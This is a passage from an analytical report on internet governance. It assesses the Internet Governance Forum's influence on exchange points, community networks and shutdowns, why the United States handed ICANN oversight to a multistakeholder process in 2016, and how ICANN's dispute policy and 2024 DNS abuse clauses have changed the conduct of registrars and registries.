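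The Internet Society's explanation has also shifted. Its 2017 brochure attributed the growth in African exchanges to its sustained efforts with partners such as AXIS, Packet Clearing House and AfriNIC, the African registry for internet addresses, and did not mention the IGF. In 2025, when the forum's mandate was up for review, the society and ICANN listed the same growth among the IGF's effects. Both accounts could be true, since the society's staff also spoke at the IGF, but the earlier one includes specific people, money and equipment.

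Those staff also had other places to meet. In 2010 the African technical community set a target of making 80% of traffic locally accessible by 2020, according to the Internet Society's *Moving Toward an Interconnected Africa* (2021). That year the society also launched the Africa Peering and Interconnection Forum, a yearly meeting where providers, exchanges and regulators discuss connecting their networks. Without the IGF, people who wanted to build exchanges would probably have met there.

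Money was not enough either. LuxDev's evaluators found that 18 countries had taken no steps to set up an exchange although funding was available, and they gave the programme a weak score for sustainability. Luciani and Souter think competition in telecommunications is the decisive condition, because a monopoly has no one to exchange traffic with. South Africa opened its market first and has by far the continent's largest exchange, owned by a data centre company that charges no connection fees. The IGF may have nudged some governments towards competition.

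The IGF probably helped here by introducing African engineers to officials and spreading advice others had already worked out, but the evidence does not support calling it a key driver.

### Licences for community networks

Community networks are a stronger case. Local people own and run them, often in rural areas where commercial providers see no profit. These groups may need a licence and permission to use radio frequencies, and rules written for large companies can prevent them from getting either.

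After discussions at the 2015 forum, campaigners, researchers and others formed a standing group within the IGF, the Dynamic Coalition on Community Connectivity. In 2016 the coalition adopted the Guadalajara Declaration, which defined community networks and recommended policies to support them. It also produced *The Community Network Manual*, a guide published with the Internet Society, the International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency) and the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university.

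Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, cited the manual when it announced its recognition of community networks in 2020. ICANN and the Internet Society quote Anatel as describing the manual as "defining an Internet access model that can be adopted and scaled". The African case lacks this kind of documentary evidence, in which an official body with power over licences names a text written by an IGF group. Anatel had the manual, though it may have already made up its mind.

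The record for other countries is less complete. Caeiro and colleagues report that Argentina, Bolivia, Kenya and Mexico, which had drawn on these discussions, have all introduced a licence for community networks. Kenya has also committed money to about 100 such networks from its universal service fund, which exists to extend access to neglected areas. Argentina's regulator spoke at the 2018 forum about radio frequencies for rural areas. However, Caeiro and colleagues don't compare the date of each licence with the timing of the coalition's work. They cite a 2018 study that found some kind of supportive rule in seven Latin American countries, but the study came only two years after the declaration, so some of those rules may have existed before it.

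The campaigners might have succeeded without the IGF. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of campaign groups, and Rizomatica, which works in Mexico, led the work, with early funding from Canadian and Swedish aid agencies in 2016. Brazil's regulator could have found a manual from a Brazilian university without the UN's help. But an interviewee close to the coalition told Caeiro and colleagues that space at the IGF let campaigners explain community networks to donors and officials who then backed them, and described what followed as a domino effect. This account is specific, and Argentina's appearance in 2018 fits it. On balance, the IGF deserves some credit for how quickly the idea spread between regulators, and a good share of the credit for the manual.

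It is much less clear how many people these licences have connected. ICANN and the Internet Society name networks in Patagonia, the Georgian mountains, the Canadian Arctic and the Everest region, and report that the society gave $3.1 million to 85 networks between 2020 and 2024. Neither report gives a total for users. The reform also required little of potential opponents, because commercial providers had mostly chosen not to serve these places. It was a shallow change, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use the term for treaties, though useful for the villages concerned.

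### National and regional forums

The IGF's format has spread more widely than any of its texts. Caeiro and colleagues counted 162 national and regional IGFs in 2023, more than six times as many as in 2011, and ICANN and the Internet Society put the number above 180 in 2025. Local organisers set up these meetings and choose the topics. One interviewee said the value of the IGF "actually sits in" them. There is a good argument for that view, because the officials who attend a national meeting can change national rules.

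The Caribbean forum has the longest record. The Caribbean Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, convened it in 2005, before the global IGF had met. In 2009 participants produced a regional policy framework with priorities and the parties responsible for each, and they have updated it since. ICANN and the Internet Society credit the forum's work with encouraging exchange points in the region. But because the forum predates the IGF and has a standing organisation behind it, it might have done the same without any global meeting. The number of national forums shows how much interest there was in holding them, but finding out whether governments acted on them requires checking each country.

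### Internet shutdowns

Exchange points and community networks save money or reach people whom nobody else serves. Internet shutdowns are a harder test of the forum's influence, because the government that orders one expects to gain from it. Officials tell providers to cut access, often during protests, elections or fighting, so that people cannot organise or send out pictures.

Participants have discussed internet shutdowns at the IGF for years, including in a 2017 workshop on how international cooperation could address internet disruptions. APC (2026) values the forum as one of the few places where people with different views can openly discuss shutdowns and censorship.

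Discussing internet shutdowns at the IGF did little to constrain two of the governments that hosted it. Egypt held the 2009 meeting in Sharm el-Sheikh, and in January 2011 it cut off internet access for almost the whole country during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Hosting brings a government prestige and is about the only thing connected with the IGF that a government could be denied. Ethiopia was still able to hold the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa when most of its northern region of Tigray had been offline since war broke out there in November 2020.

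Two cases are not enough to rule out that the IGF has influenced a government's decision about a shutdown. A government that considered a shutdown and decided against it would leave little trace, and campaigners who met at the forum may have become better at exposing the shutdowns that did happen. But neither impact report lists a reduction in shutdowns among its main findings, where one would be expected to appear.

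### Critics and defenders

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who favour multistakeholder governance. At the IGF's June 2025 meeting in Norway, the Internet Governance Project, Milton Mueller's research group, circulated a paper calling for an end to the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process that created the forum. The paper argues that engineers and companies were already governing the internet themselves between 1996 and 2000, and that the summit began as a hostile reaction by governments. It estimates that commercial, social and private activity produced at least 90% of the development the summit called for. As an example of failure, it cites the summit's Digital Solidarity Fund, which was meant to expand access in Africa.

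The group wanted to keep the IGF but detach it from the UN and make it permanent and independent, alongside bodies such as ICANN. The history of exchange points supports part of this argument, since providers' associations started most of the early ones and a private company owns the largest. But the African Union, an EU fund and the World Bank paid for much of the growth after 2012, which counts against the group's low opinion of multilateral institutions.

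Critics inside the forum focus on follow-up. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) summarises a debate among people who help to run it. Wout de Natris, who works in one of the IGF's coalitions, said that the forum's groups produce work between annual meetings that few people know about and that rarely influences policy. David Souter, an expert on technology and development, asked how much the forum affects thinking in major governments, the World Bank or the boardrooms of technology companies.

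Defenders reply that because the IGF makes no decisions, its participants can speak frankly and change their minds, whereas delegates negotiating a text guard their positions. Cassa and Esterhuysen describe the IGF as a place that prepares decisions others will make. Caeiro and colleagues say this kind of discussion eased the end of US oversight of ICANN, though heise online gives more weight to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. When Caeiro and colleagues asked participants what the world would lose without the IGF, the answers included a source of learning, contact with people from other fields and influence for poorer countries.

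That defence explains why the IGF's effects would be hard to see, but it does not show that they are large, and people who attend a meeting are badly placed to judge what would have replaced it. The community networks case suggests a way to make the effects easier to see, because there a small group turned discussion into a written guide that a regulator could use and cite. Several participants in the 2026 debate want more results of this kind. Jordan Carter, of the body that runs Australia's .au domain, proposed that the forum develop recommendations on one or two topics a year, for those who choose to take part. Craig Stanley-Adamson, a British official, wanted clearer and more usable results, but no formal recommendations.

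### A permanent forum

UN General Assembly resolution 80/173 made the IGF permanent in December 2025. Until then, the forum's mandate expired every five or ten years unless governments renewed it. The resolution also calls for stable funding, a stronger secretariat within the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and closer links with other UN processes.

It also asks the forum to set up a dialogue among governments. The Internet Governance Project reports that some states, particularly developing countries in the G77 and China, had wanted a separate forum for governments only. Under the compromise, governments will talk to one another inside the IGF, with other participants involved. The project thinks this could work, since governments would form their positions where companies and campaigners can respond. But it worries that absorbing the IGF into the UN will make internet governance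 more multilateral.

The government dialogue matters more to the forum's influence than permanence does. Ministers and regulators are the people who can adopt a text, and the IGF has struggled to attract them, especially from poorer countries. Better attendance would make governments more likely to adopt what the forum produces. The forum would still have no way to hold governments to what they said, and the resolution does not provide one. Funding is also unsettled, as the Internet Society wants to move away from voluntary contributions, while Stanley-Adamson credits them with part of the forum's past success.

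The approaching 2025 review prompted both impact reports. Now that the forum is permanent and has no renewal date, fewer people will have a reason to pay for another. Cassa and Esterhuysen warn that, without reform, permanent status could entrench the forum's existing weaknesses.

The IGF will hold its first annual meeting under its new status in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. APC reports that organisers expect more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries. Carter suggested using the meeting for a trial session on a single dispute, such as age limits for social media. The session would set out the options and pass them to the bodies that will decide. It would also produce a dated document that an evaluator could later compare with the laws that followed.

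## Why did the United States give up its control over ICANN?

On 1 October 2016 the United States let a contract with ICANN expire, ending the last formal power that any single government held over the internet's central records. This is the largest transfer of state authority credited to a multistakeholder process. The evidence suggests that Washington decided to give up control mainly for diplomatic reasons. Participants in the multistakeholder process then worked out what would replace US oversight, within limits that Washington had set.

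### What the United States controlled

Besides making policy for domain names, ICANN performs the IANA functions: it keeps the master records of domain name endings, internet addresses and protocol numbers (the codes that let different programs interpret one another's messages). Until 2016 it did this under contract to NTIA, a Commerce Department agency.

The contract mattered most for the root zone, the list of all working domain endings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, ICANN decided on changes, such as adding an ending, and NTIA had to approve them. Verisign, under a separate agreement with NTIA, maintained the official file that the internet's root servers hold. On paper, the US government could therefore keep any ending off the internet.

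In practice NTIA never refused a request, and the briefing describes its role as clerical. But a government can influence a decision by threatening a veto. According to the scholar Milton Mueller, quoted by the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, the Bush administration came under pressure at home and threatened to block .xxx, a domain ending for pornography, if ICANN approved it. The ending reached the root zone only after five years, an independent review and a businessman's willingness to spend millions.

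The contract also obliged ICANN to remain an American corporation and do the work in the United States. Supporters valued the arrangement as a "backstop" because NTIA could step in if ICANN went bankrupt or fell under the control of one interest group.

### Sixteen years of postponement

The United States had promised from the start to give up its control. Its 1998 policy paper on internet names set a deadline of 30 September 2000 for a full handover to the private sector. The government missed that deadline and a later target of autumn 2006.

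Mueller blames the delay in ending US control largely on ICANN's early disorder. In the interview *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller recalls that the Commerce Department approved ICANN on condition that it create a membership with some role in electing the board. ICANN put off the elections, reduced the number of elected seats, sidelined the critics who won them and then abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN to act alone, so the US government kept control.

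Other governments' objections at the World Summit on the Information Society did not change this. IP-Watch (2006) reported that in July 2006 the head of NTIA reaffirmed the commitment to privatise, but that the government had decided to keep control of changes to the root zone. Managing IP's *Internet management to stay in US hands* reports that at another point the Commerce Department dismayed ICANN by ruling that only US companies could compete to manage the root zone.

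### From Dubai to the announcement

The dispute sharpened in December 2012, when governments met in Dubai at a conference of the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to revise the treaty on international telecommunications. Many developing countries voted for more government control, and Caeiro and colleagues report that the United States and 55 other countries walked out or refused to sign the revised treaty. Mueller recalls that delegates kept raising a contradiction in the American position, since the United States argued for governance without governments while its own government oversaw ICANN.

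In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began disclosing the scale of the agency's surveillance. In September Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN General Assembly that her country would propose a new international framework for governing the internet. On 7 October the heads of ICANN and the other main technical bodies met in Uruguay and issued the Montevideo Statement. It linked the surveillance to the management of the internet and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments and other groups on an equal footing. These organisations had worked comfortably under US oversight for years before publicly calling for its end.

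NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to hand over its role, and asked ICANN to convene the people who would design a replacement. Their plan needed broad support and had to strengthen the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that used the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in its place.

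Six weeks later Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on the future of internet governance. Speakers from government, business and civil society queued in separate lines, and the chairs called on each line in turn, so a minister might have to wait for a campaigner to speak first. The participants welcomed the American announcement and asked that the discussion reach beyond ICANN's usual circle. NETmundial cannot have caused the American decision, which came first, but it meant that one of the governments angriest over Snowden's disclosures had hosted an agreement in favour of multistakeholder governance.

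At the urging of ICANN's chief executive, the World Economic Forum set up a NETmundial Initiative to carry the principles forward, but it soon failed. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Strickling at the Internet Governance Forum*, Strickling (2016) said this was mainly because its organisers had designed it from the top down without winning over business or the Internet Society. Lawrence Strickling ran NTIA during the handover and supported the initiative, so this admission is more credible than his praise for the handover.

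### Two years of drafting

ICANN formed a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities, which asked the users of each set of records for a separate proposal. The organisations that handle internet addresses and protocol numbers finished theirs in January 2015. ICANN already did this work for them under agreements, so they had little to change.

Domain names took longer, because ICANN both made the policy and kept the records. The working group on names had 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, and they disagreed about whether to create an outside body to supervise the work or trust a reformed ICANN. They settled on a compromise in which a new affiliate called Post-Transition IANA would keep the records under contract to ICANN, and a committee of the affiliate's customers would monitor the service.

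A parallel group considered how to hold ICANN's board accountable once NTIA had gone. It tested its ideas against 37 possible emergencies, including bankruptcy, a hostile lawsuit and capture by one faction. Strickling counts more than 26,000 working hours (roughly 13 years of full-time work for one person), 33,000 emails and 600 meetings and calls on the whole proposal. Legal fees came to millions of dollars. ICANN sent the plans to NTIA on 10 March 2016, and NTIA approved them on 9 June.

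### Opposition in Congress

Many Republicans in Congress thought the United States was giving away something it could never recover. They feared that China, Russia or the UN would gain influence over domain names, and some argued that only Congress could dispose of what they regarded as government property. NTIA replied that its contract with ICANN involved no property and that an agency may stop buying a service it no longer needs.

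Opponents' most effective tool was Congress's control over NTIA's budget. Spending laws for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 barred the agency from using funds to give up its role. NTIA had planned to let the contract lapse in September 2015 but extended it by a year. The second ban expressly excluded fiscal year 2017, which began on 1 October 2016, and opponents did not get a new ban by then.

Four state attorneys general also asked a federal court in Galveston, Texas, to stop the handover. The judge heard the case on the afternoon of 30 September. The judge rejected the request, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*, and the contract expired as scheduled at midnight.

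### What replaced US oversight

ICANN rewrote its bylaws to create the Empowered Community, a legal association of the groups that already took part in ICANN, such as registries, address registries, ordinary users and governments. If these groups cannot settle a dispute with the board by discussion, they can use a formal procedure of petition, consultation and escalation. This procedure lets them reject a budget or a bylaw change, remove one director or the whole board, inspect the accounts, or start an independent review whose result binds ICANN.

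| | Before 1 October 2016 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the root zone | NTIA had to approve each one | No government approval |
| Supervision of the IANA functions | NTIA, by contract | ICANN for names; the regional address registries for numbers; the internet's standards body for protocols |
| Sanction against a failing ICANN | NTIA could end the contract | The Empowered Community can remove the board |
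| ICANN's legal home | California | California |

Governments gained a seat in the Empowered Community, but the drafters limited their influence. Formal government advice now counts only if no government objects, and the board can reject it by a 60% vote. The governments' committee cannot take part when the community decides whether to challenge a board action based on government advice. These arrangements closely matched NTIA's condition. A panel of corporate governance experts commissioned by NTIA (2016) judged the risk of a takeover by governments or companies "extremely remote".

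### Why Washington let go

NTIA said it was following through on a goal both parties had shared since 1997, which was to privatise the system. The early documents support this, but governments had postponed that goal for 16 years, so it cannot explain why they acted in 2014. In 2006 officials were still repeating the goal while choosing to keep control of the root zone.

Snowden's disclosures fit the timing much better, since the announcement came nine months after the first of them. But surveillance by the National Security Agency had nothing to do with the root zone, as Mueller and the Centre for Internet & Society point out. Mueller thinks the Dubai conference had already convinced the administration to give up control, and that Snowden added to the pressure. The Centre regards the disclosures as a "fig-leaf" that let NTIA answer its critics at home and do what it already wanted to do.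 The disclosures also helped opponents of the move, who argued that angry foreign governments would now find it easier to win support for control by states.

Fear of a UN takeover is the best-documented explanation, because NTIA wrote it into its March 2014 conditions for the handover. *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet* (Raustiala 2023) argues that the handover was a deliberate strategy to keep naming and numbering away from bodies such as the ITU. American diplomats could hardly oppose government control abroad while their own government exercised it. The United States would lose little by giving up a power it rarely used, and doing so would remove its opponents' best argument. The Centre for Internet & Society doubts that the danger was so pressing. It argues that by 2014 governments complained about ICANN but took part in it, and none was seriously trying to take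 it over. NTIA may also have included the condition to reassure Congress.

Foreign pressure was also strong in 2005, so it alone can't explain the handover. In *When public principals give up control over private agents*, Becker (2019) argues that a government will release a private body when powerful outsiders attack its control and the body is unlikely to change policy much afterward. In 2005 only the first condition held. By 2014 ICANN had been running the system for 16 years, and the accountability reforms that NTIA required for the handover further reduced the risk that it would change policy.

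This evidence suggests that the old policy left the United States free to give up control, ICANN's record made doing so safe, and the dispute at Dubai made keeping control diplomatically damaging. Snowden's disclosures probably brought the decision forward by some years. Without them, the next good opportunity might have been the UN's 2015 review of the World Summit on the Information Society, and a new president in 2017 might have dropped the idea. Nobody has published an internal US record that would settle the question, and Mueller, who gives the fullest account, had long campaigned for ICANN's independence.

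### What the forums contributed

Caeiro and colleagues list the handover among the IGF's indirect effects. One interviewee, from civil society in Asia and the Pacific, doubts that it would have happened without the forum. A more useful account comes from a North American government interviewee, who describes talking to people informally at the IGF and using what they said in policy recommendations.

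The timing suggests that these conversations affected how people received the handover more than whether it took place. Mentions of the IANA functions in the IGF's annual reports peaked in 2014, after the announcement, and the subject disappeared from the reports once the handover was complete. Caeiro and colleagues read its disappearance as a sign of universal acceptance, but it could equally mean that people had nothing left to decide.

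ICANN's own contribution was larger, because it gave the United States a body to hand control to. If no multistakeholder body had already been running the system, the United States would have had to choose in 2014 between keeping control and giving it to governments, and it would almost certainly have kept it. The participants in ICANN's process also wrote the replacement rules, including the power to dismiss the board. NTIA had not specified these rules in its announcement.

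Their choice of where to base ICANN was limited. Strickling told Congress that moving ICANN or the IANA functions out of the United States would probably fail the stability test. The Centre for Internet & Society complains that the working groups barely discussed the matter, and that the new bylaws make it almost impossible to move the affiliate out of California. It also disputes that the process was global, since three in five registrars were American and fewer than one in a hundred were African.

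Judged by the four steps, the process produced a plan, NTIA and ICANN adopted it, and the US government stopped approving changes to the root zone. The effect on the internet is harder to find, because NTIA had never refused a change and had promised that ordinary users would notice nothing. IANA (2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive clean audit of the digital key that protects the root zone. Because the audits are yearly, the run began several years before the handover, so it is evidence of continuity. NTIA had asked for continuity, but the audits don't show how the new arrangement would cope with a serious dispute.

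### The sale of .org

An early test came in November 2019, when the Internet Society agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs .org, to a private equity firm called Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. ICANN had removed the price caps on .org names a few months earlier. Charities feared higher fees, and PBS News reported on protests in January 2020.

The registry's contract with ICANN let ICANN's board refuse a change of control. On 15 April 2020 Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the deal and warning that his office would take whatever action it thought necessary. He had authority to act because the state's attorney general supervises Californian charities, and ICANN is one. The board refused on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that owed duties to investors, and to the $360 million of debt that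 the deal would place on the registry.

Campaigners can reasonably claim some credit for this result, since the protests had been running for months and the board had already asked the buyers for more information. But the letter came only 15 days before the vote, from an official who could take ICANN to court, and it probably had considerable influence. The Empowered Community's new powers do not include a veto over the sale of a registry, and it could have challenged the decision or removed directors only after the board had acted. NTIA's old power would not have applied directly either, because .org would have stayed in the root zone under its new owner. The effective check came from a contract and the law of the state where ICANN is based, although critics of American jurisdiction had wanted ICANN to move out of its reach.

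### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and the other Russian domain endings and to shut down the root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, saying that ICANN had to remain neutral and that its policies did not let it disconnect a country's domain ending on its own authority.

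Removing .ru would have damaged Russian government and business sites, as well as independent sites where Russians could learn about the war. It would also have shown every government that ICANN could disconnect a country. Before 2016, such a removal would have needed NTIA's approval, so the US government would have had to answer Ukraine itself. ICANN's refusal is good evidence that it can resist a sympathetic request from a government with no legal authority over it.

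It is weaker evidence of how ICANN would respond to an order from the United States. American sanctions law still binds ICANN like any other Californian corporation. The Centre for Internet & Society had proposed a limited legal immunity for the core technical operators, like the immunity UN bodies have from the laws of their host countries, but the drafters did not adopt it. An opinion article on CircleID, an internet policy site, notes that no treaty guarantees any state's access to the root zone.

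### Attempts to regain control

No US government appears to have tried to take the IANA functions back since 2016, though some people close to ICANN think it could happen. In CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, published around the start of March 2026, the lawyer Michael Palage warned that ICANN might provoke an executive order reclaiming them. He was concerned about a plan that would let a new council remove operators of the root servers, the machines that give out the contents of the root zone. Twelve organisations run these servers, including NASA and two parts of the US military. Palage recalled that Stephen Miller, an adviser to Donald Trump, had condemned the handover in 2016. Mueller replied in the comments that the servers belong to a global system, and that calling them American infrastructure would encourage China, India and Russia to demand servers of their own.

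The administration has publicly emphasized other priorities. In June, the head of NTIA described the agency's work on radio spectrum, broadband and emergency communications to a House subcommittee and did not mention ICANN (Roth 2026, *Written Statement of Arielle Roth*). One statement is weak evidence, but it was an obvious occasion for the agency to make its case if it was preparing to reclaim the root zone.

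The root server plan has also drawn criticism from within the technical community. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* reports that the council would have 24 votes, half of them held by the operators it is meant to oversee. In October 2026 the Internet Architecture Board, which guides the internet's technical standards, told ICANN that such a council could not hold the operators to account and asked for six changes, including votes for governments and ordinary users. ICANN's board was still considering the plan that month.

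## Has ICANN changed how domain-name companies behave?

ICANN can end a company's right to sell domain names, a power the IGF has never had. Companies follow its 1999 policy on disputed names almost automatically. They also seem to act faster against phishing and similar crimes since ICANN's 2024 clauses on them took effect, though it is uncertain how much of that change ICANN caused. ICANN's participants argued for well over a decade about the public records of who owns a name, until a European law settled the main point.

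### From discussion to obligation

Policy for generic domain names starts in the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN where registries, registrars, businesses and civil society groups meet. Its council asks ICANN's staff to define the problem in an issue report and check that it falls within ICANN's remit. If the council then votes to open a policy process, a working group publishes draft recommendations, takes comments and returns a revised draft to the council. If the council approves the draft, ICANN's board votes on it.

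Registries and registrars form one half of the council's voting structure, and commercial and non-commercial users form the other. A recommendation needs a majority in both halves, so either the companies that would have to obey a policy or the users can block it.

ICANN's board can bind companies by vote because every registry and registrar agrees in its contract to follow "consensus policies" that ICANN adopts later, within a list of permitted subjects. A registrar that wants to sell .com names must therefore accept all of these policies, whereas a member of a voluntary forum can choose which pledges to make.

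ICANN can also change the contract. Its staff negotiate new wording with representatives of the companies, and the companies then vote on it. If enough of them approve and ICANN's board agrees, the new wording binds every company, including those that voted against it.

Enforcement usually starts with a complaint from the public or an audit. ICANN's compliance staff ask the company for evidence, and most companies fix the problem at this stage, while the case is still confidential. If a company does not, ICANN publishes a notice of breach. A registrar then has 21 days to fix the problem before ICANN may suspend or end its accreditation. If ICANN ends the accreditation, it moves the registrar's domain names to another registrar so that customers keep them.

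Few cases lead to a public notice of breach. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) lists 3,919 enforcement actions across all its rules between April 2024 and December 2025, but only 22 such notices. That could mean the threat of losing accreditation works so well that ICANN rarely has to carry it out, or that ICANN is lenient. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the monthly figures on informal cases don't name companies. ICANN does sometimes carry out the threat, however. Staff reported 18 formal notices that involved faults in the technical service for looking up a domain name's owner, and eight of those ended in termination.

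### Disputes over names

In the 1990s people registered names that matched well-known brands, hoping to sell them to the brand's owner, a practice known as cybersquatting. The owner could sue, but the registrant might live in another country. The US government asked the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, to study the problem, and in April 1999 WIPO recommended a single procedure for handling these disputes. That August ICANN's board adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP), which was based largely on WIPO's recommendation and became binding through ICANN's contracts.

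Anyone who registers a generic name agrees to the policy in the small print. A trademark owner files a complaint with one of several approved providers, of which WIPO is the largest, and pays a fee that starts at $1,500 there. The registrar locks the name so that the registrant can't move it, and the registrant has 20 days to reply. One or three independent panellists then decide the case on paper. The complainant has to prove three things:

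- the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark;
- the registrant has no rights or legitimate interest in the name;
- the registrant registered the name, and is using it, in bad faith.

A complainant who proves all three can have the name cancelled or transferred, but gets no damages. The registrar waits ten business days and then carries out the decision, unless the registrant has gone to court.

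WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain-name cases in 2025, slightly more than the 6,192 in 2023 and 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO puts its total over 25 years at more than 80,000. Its figures also cover disputes under the separate policies of some country-code domains. The total number of decisions under ICANN's policy from all five providers fell very slightly in 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. WIPO's competitors issue about 44% of those decisions, so a record at WIPO need not mean more disputes overall.

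Complainants nearly always win. GigaLaw's *Domain Dispute Digest* (2025) lists 3,015 outcomes for the second quarter of 2025: 2,840 transfers (94%), 153 denials and 22 cancellations. Critics of the policy have long objected that the complainant chooses the provider, which gives providers a reason to please trademark owners. But the success rate would also be high if owners paid the fee only when their case was strong, so the rate alone doesn't show whether providers favor them.

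ICANN's dispute policy is good evidence that ICANN changes how companies behave. It applies to every registrar of generic names, so the result can't be explained by which registrars chose to take part. A registrar gains nothing from transferring a customer's domain name to someone else, and without the policy most would probably have waited for a court order. American trademark owners would have had a remedy anyway, because the United States passed its own law against cybersquatting in November 1999. ICANN added a single procedure that works wherever the registrar and the registrant are.

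The policy has also spread beyond ICANN's contracts. WIPO now settles disputes for 87 country-code domains, whose registries ICANN can't compel to adopt the policy, and has handled nearly 10,000 such cases. Some of those registries use the uniform policy and others a variant. They had the same problem, and a ready-made policy with years of published decisions was easy to adopt.

The policy's effect on cybersquatting is harder to judge, because a steady caseload could mean that the policy deters most squatters or that most owners don't bother to complain.

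### The 2024 abuse clauses

Criminals often steal passwords or infect computers using domain names they bought for a few dollars. ICANN's contracts define DNS abuse as phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. Since 2013 its contract with registrars had required them to accept and investigate reports of abuse, but had not clearly required them to stop it.

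New clauses in ICANN's contracts took effect on 5 April 2024. When a registrar has "actionable evidence" that someone is using a domain name for DNS abuse, it must "promptly take the appropriate mitigation action(s)" needed to stop or disrupt the abuse. Registries have a similar duty. A company can meet this duty by suspending the name, but it can choose a milder measure if criminals have broken into an innocent owner's website, since suspension may then do more harm than good.

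The clauses came from negotiation rather than a policy process. According to *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, by ICANN's committee of governments (the GAC), ICANN published the draft for comment in May 2023. The governments supported it but asked for changes, including on the definition of abuse, monitoring and the consequences of breaking the rules. ICANN put the original text to a vote. Registries approved it by 80% and registrars by 94%, and the board accepted it unchanged in January 2024.

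Downs and colleagues argued that parties to treaties mostly sign what they already intend to do. The same objection could be raised about the 94% majority, since many large registrars were already acting on abuse. The clauses matter more for companies that would never have joined a voluntary scheme, because the vote bound them too.

ICANN published its two-year enforcement figures on 2 June 2026. NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary by a registrar subject to the rules, counts nearly 530 investigations, more than 480 of them resolved. About 66% led a company to stop the abuse, and another 8% led one to disrupt it. The investigations directly contributed to action against more than 25,000 abusive domain names.

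Interisle, a consulting firm that studies online crime, estimates how many names criminals registered specifically for phishing. Its annual figures in Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* add up to about 3.5 million for the two years from May 2024 to April 2026, nearly the same period as ICANN's figure. ICANN's 25,000 names are about 0.7% of that total. The comparison is rough because ICANN's figure includes harms other than phishing, Interisle's includes country-code names outside ICANN's reach, and a name could appear in both of Interisle's years.

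ICANN's staff argue that the direct count misses most of the effect. When an investigation exposes a weak process, they require a remediation plan, and companies completed 37 such plans for DNS abuse by December 2025. The best example is the registry that runs .top, which had a reputation for abuse. It changed its systems after ICANN sent it the first notice of breach under the clauses, in July 2024. According to ICANN, the registry then detected and acted on more than 450,000 malicious names within a few months. ICANN did not publish what the registry had been doing beforehand, so some of those names might have gone offline anyway.

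ICANN later audited 21 domain endings with help from the accounting firm KPMG and found faults such as poor abuse contacts, but the registries had fixed every fault related to DNS abuse by the time the audit closed. One registry had been under a notice of breach, and the auditors found nothing wrong with the processes it had changed. Independent measurements are valuable because ICANN was assessing its own enforcement.

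### Why the measurements disagree

The DNS Research Federation, which also wrote the IGF impact study discussed earlier, has tracked how quickly companies act on phishing and malware. It collects about 10,000 reports a day from blocklists, the databases of dangerous addresses that security groups share, and checks how long each domain keeps working. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the share of reports on which a registry or registrar acted within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share acted on within seven days rose from 20% to about 55%.

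The NetBeacon Institute, which Public Interest Registry set up to work on DNS abuse, reports that 80 to 90% of names are dealt with each month. Three differences in counting explain most of the gap. The Federation uses periods of one and seven days, and NetBeacon uses 30 days. If blocklists report the same name on several days, the Federation counts each day's report and NetBeacon counts the name once. The Federation counts only action by a registry or registrar that stops the name working, while NetBeacon also counts action by others, such as the website's host.

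An invented example shows how much this matters. Blocklists report domain name A once, and the registrar disables it the same day. They report name B at noon on ten consecutive days, and the registrar disables it an hour after the last report. They report name C once, and the hosting company deletes its fake page that day, but the name stays active.

| Counting rule | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
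| Federation, within 24 hours | 12 reports; success for A and for B's last report | 2 of 12, or 17% |
| Federation, within seven days | 12 reports; success for A and for B's last seven reports | 8 of 12, or 67% |
| NetBeacon, within 30 days | 3 names; success for all of them | 3 of 3, or 100% |

Both counts are correct. The DNS Research Federation's 24-hour figure is closer to what a victim experiences. *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025), the Federation's interim account of the same project, cites research that malicious names are active for only four to six hours on average. NetBeacon's figure better shows whether someone eventually dealt with the problem.

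The Federation also treats 24 hours as the contract's standard, but the clause on DNS abuse requires prompt action and sets no number of hours. The 24-hour deadline is for reviewing certain reports of illegal activity. The Federation starts counting when a blocklist lists the address, and the registrar may not have received any evidence by then. A low score therefore shows that people were exposed to harm, but not that a company broke its contract.

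We can't credit the clauses with the improvement on this evidence. The Federation's data start five months after the clauses took effect, so we can't tell from them whether companies had been speeding up since 2022 or changed sharply in April 2024. The European Union was also introducing a new cyber security directive, NIS2, with duties for registries and registrars. The Federation wrote in 2025 that it was too early to tell whether the clauses were the reason. A better test would compare generic names with country-code names, which ICANN's clauses don't cover, using the same blocklists before and after April 2024.

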